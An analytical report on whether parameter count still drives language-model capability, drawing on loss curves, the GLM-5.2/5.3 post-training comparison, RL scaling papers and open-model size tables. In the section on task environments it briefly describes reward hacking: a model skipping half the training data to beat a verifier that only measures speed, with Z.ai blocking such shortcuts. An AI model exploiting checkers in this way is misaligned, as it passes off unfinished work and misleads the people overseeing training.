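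Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Tokens that hold more text are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the flat period, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. The test set is also small. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set with the same tokenizer, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some independent support for the scale.

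In December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

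| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, according to IT之家. This is weak evidence about their size. Under the 6ND rule, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens within that budget could have up to about 560 billion active parameters, plus any number of additional parameters in idle experts.

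GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. Better pretraining, and perhaps size itself, was therefore still raising scores in a period when OpenAI's other base models hardly improved. Yet o3 scored twelve points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The table doesn't include a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the larger model would have gained at least as much from it.

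## What post-training adds when the base model is unchanged

OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite a worse pretraining loss, but the two have different base models of unknown size. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in post-training, so any reliable difference in their scores must come from it.

Tang attributed the improvement to about a month of extra reinforcement learning on long tasks. Distillation may also have contributed. The cloud company Baseten's explainer, *GLM-5.3*, describes a method in which the model writes answers itself and learns to match probabilities supplied by several teachers, which specialize in subjects such as code or mathematics. If the teachers were larger than GLM-5.3, some of the improvement would come from size. However, *GLM-5* describes distillation between stages of one model's training, so the teachers were probably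 versions of the same model, at the same size.

### Building tasks and checkers

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score. For an AI agent, that means building an environment, which is a working computer system with a job to do in it. In one of Z.ai's environments, the model gets a cluster of chips, storage, internal documents, code and past experiment results, as an engineer would. It has to find out why a training system is slow, fix it, and prove that the new version is faster and still correct. According to Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, some of the tasks would take an experienced engineer several days.

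Z.ai needed far more of these environments than its staff could build by hand, so it had AI agents do much of the work. Research agents collected patterns from real jobs and turned them into environments with many dependent steps. A judge agent then attempted each task to check that it was solvable. For some tasks, agents also wrote the verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. These agents did not see the reference solution, which presumably made their verifiers less likely to reward only solutions that resembled it.

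Before using a verifier, Z.ai checked that it accepted a known correct solution and rejected both an unfinished attempt and one in which the agent did nothing. A verifier can pass these checks and still be easy to fool. If it only times the training system, for example, it will reward a model that speeds up training by skipping half the data. Z.ai therefore looked for such shortcuts in models' attempts at the tasks and blocked them. The process still takes a lot of human work.

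Long tasks also slow GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem with their average. One attempt may finish in minutes and another in hours, and training on the group can't start until the slowest is done. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, including Tang, 2026) describes SAO, the method Z.ai used instead. SAO makes one attempt per problem and trains on it as soon as it ends. Instead of using a group average, it has a second model predict how well the attempt should go, and training reinforces attempts that do better than predicted. SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, because such tokens can destabilize training.

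Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a Qwen model with 30 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model scored 23.0% at the start, 27.0% after training with an improved version of GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. In the math experiments, training with ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while training with SAO continued for around a thousand. Someone who had tried only ordinary GRPO could have concluded that the model had reached its limit. These experiments cover one model size, so they don't show whether a larger model would benefit more.

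### Where the scores rose

The table shows selected scores from the model card, *GLM-5.3*. The last column divides the gain by the number of points GLM-5.2 had left to gain, since a model that starts at 81 can't rise by 24.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work in a command-line terminal) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 25% |
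| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 19.4 | 42.5 | 29% |
| AutomationBench (automating office workflows) | 26.2 | 48.2 | 30% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38% |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (an easier terminal test) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 38% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 | 6% |

By this measure, the seven-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is as large as the 21-point gain on DeepSWE. Part of the Terminal-Bench gain comes from a change in the test setup, though. GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model operate a computer, while GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 in a different program. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 in Claude Code, which cuts the gain to 5.5 points. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is small enough to be chance.

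Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert points out that public rankings directly affect the company's share price, and that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. He still considers the scores real. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, which only Z.ai could train for, the score rose from 23.4% to 34.5%.

Independent tests confirm a large improvement, but only on some kinds of work. The next table combines the August index scores with results from a later side-by-side comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*.

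| Artificial Analysis test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, August 2026 version | 53 | 60 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 28 | 62 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51 | 59 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 78 | 80 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41 | 42 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 21 | 19 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall, minus errors) | 4 | 14 |

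Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. On version 4.3, GLM-5.3 scores 45 and GLM-5.2 an estimated 39. By November, after another revision of the index, Artificial Analysis' page *GLM-5.3* listed the model's score as 32, although the model had not become worse.

### Knowledge and reasoning without tools

On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 54.7% to 62.5% in Z.ai's own tests when the models could use tools, but it barely changed when they couldn't. GLM-5.3 evidently became better at using tools to find missing information or calculate answers.

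A model's AA-Omniscience score can rise without any new knowledge, so GLM-5.3's gain on it may not be an exception. The score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives GLM-5.3's accuracy as 34%, so its score of 14 implies that it answered about 20% of questions wrong and declined about 46%. A model that knew the same facts but guessed more often, with 34% right and 30% wrong, would score 4, as GLM-5.2 did. The whole gain could therefore come from the model learning when not to guess.

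So, as Tang's account predicts, there is no clear sign that the extra post-training added factual knowledge. His account also suggests that reasoning should improve, but the evidence for that is mixed. The model got no better at research-level physics and only slightly better at reasoning over long documents. It improved mostly at work that takes many steps with tools, such as writing and testing code. This may reflect the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 had already scored 99.2% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, so Z.ai had little to gain from more training on similar problems.

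Post-training can also raise scores by teaching a model to write more, as Hu and colleagues suggested for the DeepSeek models. This can't be the explanation on Z.ai's coding benchmark, because GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting and GLM-5.2 about 96,000. But on the August version of the Artificial Analysis index, the average cost of a task rose from $0.44 with GLM-5.2 to $0.68 with GLM-5.3. Both models have the same price per token, so GLM-5.3 was processing more tokens, perhaps because it kept working on long tasks that GLM-5.2 abandoned. Some of its lead on that index may therefore come from extra computation per task.

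### What a comparison at one size leaves open

A model with 753 billion parameters can score higher than GLM-5.2 did. A developer can get a better coding agent without pretraining a larger base model, and Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) described the release as a bet on this.

The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 doesn't show what more parameters would have done, because no larger model got the same training. If Z.ai had also given a 1.5-trillion-parameter model the same extra month of training, and it had scored 80 on DeepSWE instead of 67, size would still matter a great deal, but the published scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would be the same as they are now.

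The result doesn't test the effect of depth either, because the number of layers didn't change. If anything, it shows that a developer can greatly improve performance on long tasks without adding layers.

### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

To find out whether post-training can replace size, we need to know how far it can take a model of a given size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

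R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on mathematics problems held back from training, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value measured for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, a model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which further reinforcement learning on the same problems adds almost nothing.

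Like the Chinchilla formula, this one partly has its conclusion built in, since an S-shaped curve always levels off. But when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, it accurately predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which was clearly wrong. This is unusually good evidence of saturation as training compute increases, but model size was fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of size.

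The ceiling depends on the training recipe. With an earlier recipe, calculating the scores for the next token more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although the model learned more slowly at first. The formula also applies only to a fixed set of training problems. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 new and harder tasks, which may have raised its ceiling instead of just bringing the model closer to the old one.

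Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters and about 109 billion in total. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its projected performance limit was much higher. The smaller model couldn't have caught up by training longer, because its performance had almost levelled off.

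This counts against the idea that post-training makes size irrelevant, at least at this scale. But it compares only two models, which also differ in architecture and pretraining. Scout has about twice the active parameters and 14 times the total, so we can't tell which increase raised the ceiling. The figure of one sixth also excludes pretraining, which a developer choosing between a larger base and more post-training would have to include.

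Reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pretraining when developers began to scale it. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that ratio, doubling reinforcement learning takes about as much compute as adding 4% more pretraining, which helps explain why it seemed the better use of money. That advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning approaches its performance ceiling, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

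### Learning rates at different sizes

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers more sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each run three times. These models share a design, so size varied more cleanly than in Khatri and colleagues' comparison. The share of problems a model got wrong, L, followed

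log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, C is compute, and E sets the starting level. The important quantity, k, is how quickly a model learns. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the errors. Larger models had a higher k and so gained more from the same compute, but k rose little above 32 billion parameters. By the formula, k is half its maximum for a model of size N₀ and 90% of its maximum for a model nine times that size.

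Model size can still matter even if k stops rising. Reinforcement learning would then remove errors from two large models at the same proportional rate, but the larger one can keep the lead it started with. Suppose one model gets 50% of the problems wrong and a larger one 40%. If training removes a fifth of each model's errors, their error rates fall to 40% and 32%.

The saturation in k is also less certain than the rise before it. Qwen 2.5 has no models above 72 billion parameters, so the claim depends heavily on the two largest. The formula for k also has to level off at some size. In the formula's favour, Tan and colleagues fitted it to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and correctly predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They got equally close fits with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the largest Llama reached only about 50% accuracy,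 compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen. Since these two models are nearly the same size, the difference presumably comes from what each had learned before reinforcement learning.

With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps, but the larger model won once the budget grew. When Tan and colleagues gave every model the same number of training problems, the larger models did better throughout. A developer short of compute may prefer a smaller base model, while one short of good tasks has a reason to use a bigger one. Environments like Z.ai's are expensive to build, so the shortage of tasks could matter more as tasks get harder.

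In Tan and colleagues' formula, errors keep falling towards zero, whereas Khatri and colleagues' formula has a ceiling. Tan and colleagues' runs can't rule out a ceiling further on, because they were much shorter and probably ended while scores were still rising quickly. Tan and colleagues' models improved only slightly on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles, so a bigger base model evidently doesn't guarantee that training on one subject will carry over to others.

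None of these experiments increases total parameters while keeping active parameters the same. Nakamura and colleagues did this with their MoE models, but only in short GRPO runs. Tang's claim is about the effect of total size on long reinforcement learning, which is therefore still unmeasured.

### New abilities or better reliability

A ceiling that depends on the base model would make sense if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yue and colleagues started a long dispute over this in 2025 with the paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but could do worse with many.

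A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and the other on 1%. It averages 15.5% on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The model now averages 45% on a single attempt, but it can't solve the harder problem however many attempts it gets.

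The best-known reply, ProRL, also from 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a wide mix of reasoning tasks and reported that longer training uncovered solution strategies the base model did not have. Yue and colleagues' result might therefore reflect training that was too short or too narrow.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a Berkeley team unconnected with the one that designed Engram, found both patterns in tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming contest problems, training on mathematics alone and training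 on mathematics plus code moved the 1,024-attempt score in opposite directions.

They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers each. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method not found in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

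Those methods may not have been new to the model. If the base model uses a method once in 50 answers, a sample of 16 answers has a 72% chance of missing it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it picks each method. For example, if a model picks the right method once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that rate to one in 100, success within the same number of attempts is almost certain. A count of solved problems would make this look like a new ability, even though the base model could already use the method.

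High Pass@k scores also overstate base models' ability when the answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Some of the problems that base models appear able to solve may therefore be lucky guesses. Guessing is less of a concern for programming tasks, where a random answer almost never works.

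If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, the base model sets the limit, and developers will eventually have to improve it to make further progress. They could do that with better pretraining text or mid-training as well as more parameters, so even this view doesn't require ever larger models. If reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities, a modest base model could improve much more, which would fit Tang's argument better. ProRL's small model rivaled larger ones on some tests, but ProRL didn't give a larger model the same long training, so it doesn't show that size has stopped mattering.

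The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. On both, a base model has to solve a task occasionally before reinforcement learning can help, so if a larger model sometimes solved tasks that a smaller one never could, post-training would have more successes to reinforce.

GLM-5.3's gains are compatible with either view. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 4.6% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 3.0. If it had that chance on every task, it would solve about 28% of them at least once in seven attempts, which matches GLM-5.3's success rate with a single attempt. In that case, the extra training mostly made the model more reliable. But if GLM-5.2 always solved the same few tasks and never the others, more attempts would not have helped, and the training must have enabled the model to solve new tasks. The published averages are consistent with both cases, but anyone with the model's weights and enough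 computing time could find out which is right by running GLM-5.2 on each task several hundred times.

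## What released models of different sizes show

The experiments described so far used models much smaller than the ones Tang was writing about. Most evidence at his scale comes from released models, which nobody designed as an experiment. This evidence is available because several companies have published the sizes of models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Open models by size

The table lists large open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from largest to smallest. The scores on DeepSWE's programming tasks come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The two index columns come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so only scores within a column are comparable. The Progress Index, in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, estimates general ability from many tests, adjusting for each test's difficulty. The token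 count for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is the one Z.ai gave for GLM-5, the first model of that size. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Layers | Training tokens (trillions) | DeepSWE | Index, August 2026 | Index, late 2026 | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | – | – | – | – | 46 | 341 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 93 | – | 67.5 | 60 | – | – |
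| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400 | 95 | – | – | 56.6 | – | – | 318 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | – | – | – | 62.7 | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,100 | 52 | – | – | – | – | 26 | – |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 | 50 | – | – | – | – | 35 | 327 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 78 | 28.5 | 66.9 | 60 | 32 | 323 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 40 | 78 | 28.5 | 46.2 | 53 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | – | – | – | – | 33 | 324 |
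| K2-Horizon | 375 | 23 | – | – | – | – | 18 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | 45 | 30 | – | 57 | – | 319 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 | 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 320 |

Larger open models tend to score higher, but the relationship is loose. Across the twelve models for which Artificial Analysis lists both size and a late-2026 score, the logarithm of total size accounts for about half the variation in scores. Active parameters account for almost as much, because models with more total parameters usually also use more of them for each token. Most of the relationship comes from the largest model and the two smallest. Among the eight models with between 500 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, scores range from 18 to 35 and have hardly any relation to size.

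### Smaller models that caught up

In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. GLM-5.3 has just over a quarter of K3's total parameters and about two fifths of its active parameters.

In July, K3 led GLM-5.2 by 21 points on the programming benchmark DeepSWE but by only 2 on GPQA Diamond's science questions, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. A month later, GLM-5.3 had cut the programming gap to 0.6 points without adding parameters, so K3's size may not explain most of its earlier lead.

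GLM-5.3 did even better on software flaws, Tang's example. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting such flaws, it completed 130 within six hours, while K3 completed 70 and Qwen3.8-Max completed 26. The leading closed models were still well ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 247 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293.

Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes GLM-5.3-Flash as stronger than GLM-5.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. Flash also scores higher on the August index, with 57, according to Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, against 53 for GLM-5.2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, but their Progress Index scores differ by only two points.

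These results fit the slogan that size has stopped mattering better than they fit Tang's theory. He argues that reasoning depends on active parameters and effective depth, but GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer than half the active parameters of GLM-5.2 and only 45 layers against 78. Anyone who takes Flash's score as evidence that total parameters don't matter would have to conclude the same about active parameters and layers. More likely, newer training text, architecture and post-training outweighed all three disadvantages. Flash may also use its layers more effectively, but layer count doesn't measure that.

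One comparison among the same models favours size. The same company released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash in the same month, and the larger model scored three points higher.

By late 2026, the largest open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a clear lead. It scores 46 on the newest index, 14 points more than GLM-5.3. K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of K3 that used much more compute for post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis had measured 12.6% for K3 and 41.9% for GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI may have set up the test differently, but much of K3.1 Pro's improvement presumably comes from post-training.

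Extra post-training therefore seems to have helped the larger model a lot too, and afterwards it was ahead again. We should expect this if size and post-training both matter, but it could also mean that Moonshot AI did more or better post-training than Z.ai.

### Coding and broad knowledge

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied overall in August, but their scores differed widely between subjects. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)* compares them on the tests that make up the newer index. All scores in the table are percentages.

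| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 41.9 | 12.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work in a terminal) | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 33.5 | 40.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 17.9 | 26.9 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 11.2 | 22.0 |

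GLM-5.3 leads on tool use, and K3 leads on physics, expert questions and documents. Part of K3's lead may come from its ability to process images. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, notes that HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf give images as well as text to models that can process them, while GLM-5.3 accepts only text.

Factual recall is a cleaner comparison. When K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 46% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, compared with 33% for Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, had matched K3 on the overall index but answered only 34% correctly, about the same as K2.6, which is nearer its size. The overall index can hide such a gap because accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the total in version 5.0, so a 12-point lead in recall adds only 1.2 points.

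K3's lead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, is harder to interpret. CritPt mostly tests reasoning, so the result counts against the view that a larger total parameter count only adds knowledge. But K3 also has more active parameters and more layers than GLM-5.3, and on Tang's account both should improve reasoning.

Z.ai had mixed results when it made its models larger. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, it roughly doubled total parameters, used about a quarter more training text, and cut the number of layers from 92 to 78. The figure of 92 comes from Featherless, a company that hosts models. The model card, *GLM-5*, compares the new model with GLM-4.7, the last of the smaller generation. Scores barely changed on the AIME mathematics competition (from 92.9% to 92.7%) or on GPQA Diamond (from 85.7% to 86.0%), where both models did well. They rose from 24.8% to 30.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from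 23.5% to 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests models on software flaws.

GLM-5.2 later reached 77.2% on CyberGym at the same size, although Z.ai had by then removed the time limit. So on the kind of task Tang chose as his example, the score rose more after the model's size had doubled than it did with the doubling.

### How leading models shrank and grew again

Before Tang, Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, had described an earlier case of smaller models overtaking larger ones. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024), he wrote that parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then fell. (OpenAI has never confirmed the GPT-4 figure.) He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, though both did better than GPT-4.

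Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. A model has to be fairly small to run that fast at that price. Based on the estimated cost of running such models on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. His figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more of a guess. Open models provided firmer evidence. Llama 3.3 beat the original GPT-4 with only 70 billion parameters.

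Extra parameters could still be useful under all of his explanations. Demand for AI products had grown so quickly that running costs began to dominate, which favours small models trained for longer. Developers had also replaced Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training data with the Chinchilla rule, and they could train small models on the output of large ones. Reasoning models write many tokens that users never see, so cheap tokens had become more valuable. Companies also wanted to use more of their compute to generate training text.

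Erdil expected model sizes to grow again, partly because the change of scaling rule could happen only once. He also thought larger models would make better use of a large reasoning budget, since small ones might lose track over long texts or miss complex patterns. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. It charged $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%, while o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.3%.

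GPT-4.5 was much better than the smaller GPT-4o at both recall and mathematics, although we don't know how much of the gain came from parameters. This is evidence against the view of many disappointed commentators, who took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling up pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI did withdraw the model from its API less than five months after releasing it. The release showed that reinforcement learning was a far cheaper way to improve mathematics at the time, which supports the budget reading of Tang's claim but not the stronger ones.

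Chinese companies led the return to larger open models. Their models grew from 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3 to 1 trillion in Kimi K2, then 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8-Max and 2.8 trillion in K3 (Xataka, 2026). Just before K3, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, both with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

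Most of this growth was in parameters that are not used for each token. In 2024, Erdil listed Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, among the best open models. K3 has 23 times as many parameters but uses fewer than 123 billion for each token.

### "Big model smell"

Some users say large models have a "big model smell", an impression of breadth and judgement that smaller models don't give even when their test scores are as high. Many people used the phrase about GPT-4.5. The impression could come from a large model's knowledge of many rarely needed facts. Post-training usually concentrates on tasks that a program can score, such as code and mathematics, but an ordinary conversation can turn to a minor novelist, a regional dish or an old piece of software. A model that recognizes most of these references will seem better informed, although few tests cover them.

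The gap in factual recall between K3 and GLM-5.3 fits this explanation. The impression is weaker evidence, because users often know which model they are talking to and expect more from an expensive one. The pseudonymous AI developer kalomaze has tried to measure the quality, which is difficult partly because people can mistake a pleasant writing style for breadth.

Writing style, at least, doesn't reliably improve with model size. In Artificial Analysis's comparison of GLM-5.3 and K3, GLM-5.3, the smaller model, had a 73% chance of being the more natural-sounding and a 65% chance of being the more eloquent. K3 led only on a trait called "literate", by 54% to 46%. A fairer test of whether people can sense a model's size would hide the models' names, match their style and ask about subjects that neither developer had reason to train for.

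### Why these comparisons can't isolate size

GLM-5.3 and K3 differ in almost everything that might affect their scores. K3 has more total parameters, more active parameters, more layers and a different attention design, and it can process images. Moonshot AI attributes K3's 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in architecture and training. K3's model card doesn't give the number of training tokens, so we can't calculate how much compute its training used. Raschka makes the general point that we can't tell from a difference in index scores which design choice caused it.

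Differences in release date also bias comparisons against larger models. Methods improve quickly, so a new small model often competes with an older large one, as GLM-5.3-Flash did with GLM-5.2. Comparing models released at about the same time removes this bias but not the other problems. For example, in April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, released within about a week of it, scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Size may have contributed nothing, or Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.6, may have had better post-training.

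Another bias favours large models. A company that trains a large model and finds it no better than its small ones may never release it, so the large models we can compare are probably better than large models in general. Companies that can afford more parameters can also afford more text and more post-training.

How well a smaller model compares with larger ones can depend heavily on the choice of tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares a 375-billion-parameter model with four open models of 428 to 975 billion. The smaller model came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more in its makers' tests, but it scores 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, where GLM-5.3 scores 32. Developers can also train for well-known tests, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September, it gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming".

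Comparisons with the leading closed models are also difficult because nobody outside the companies knows their sizes. Latent Space mentions estimates of 3 to 7 trillion parameters for Claude Fable, which was only two index points ahead of the best open models in August. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that having four to nine times as many parameters as GLM-5.3 gave it almost no advantage. However, such size estimates are very uncertain, as the knowledge probes showed, and the index may understate the gap. K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it was far behind them in a British institute's test of cyber skills, and also behind in mathematics.

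### Plans for larger models

Developers still plan to build larger models. On 22 September 2026, Alibaba said Qwen 4 was in training and that its plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 included models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, Xataka reports. The *Financial Times* reports that ByteDance is pursuing a similar scale, but ByteDance hasn't confirmed this.

Moonshot AI argues against the simple version of Tang's claim. According to the summary of its technical report in Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company says open models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters while reinforcement learning became more sophisticated, and that they would reach a ceiling if developers kept applying better methods to a base of the same size. Moonshot therefore meant K3 to advance in both model size and reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues compared two models and found that the larger had the higher projected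 limit, which is compatible with this argument.

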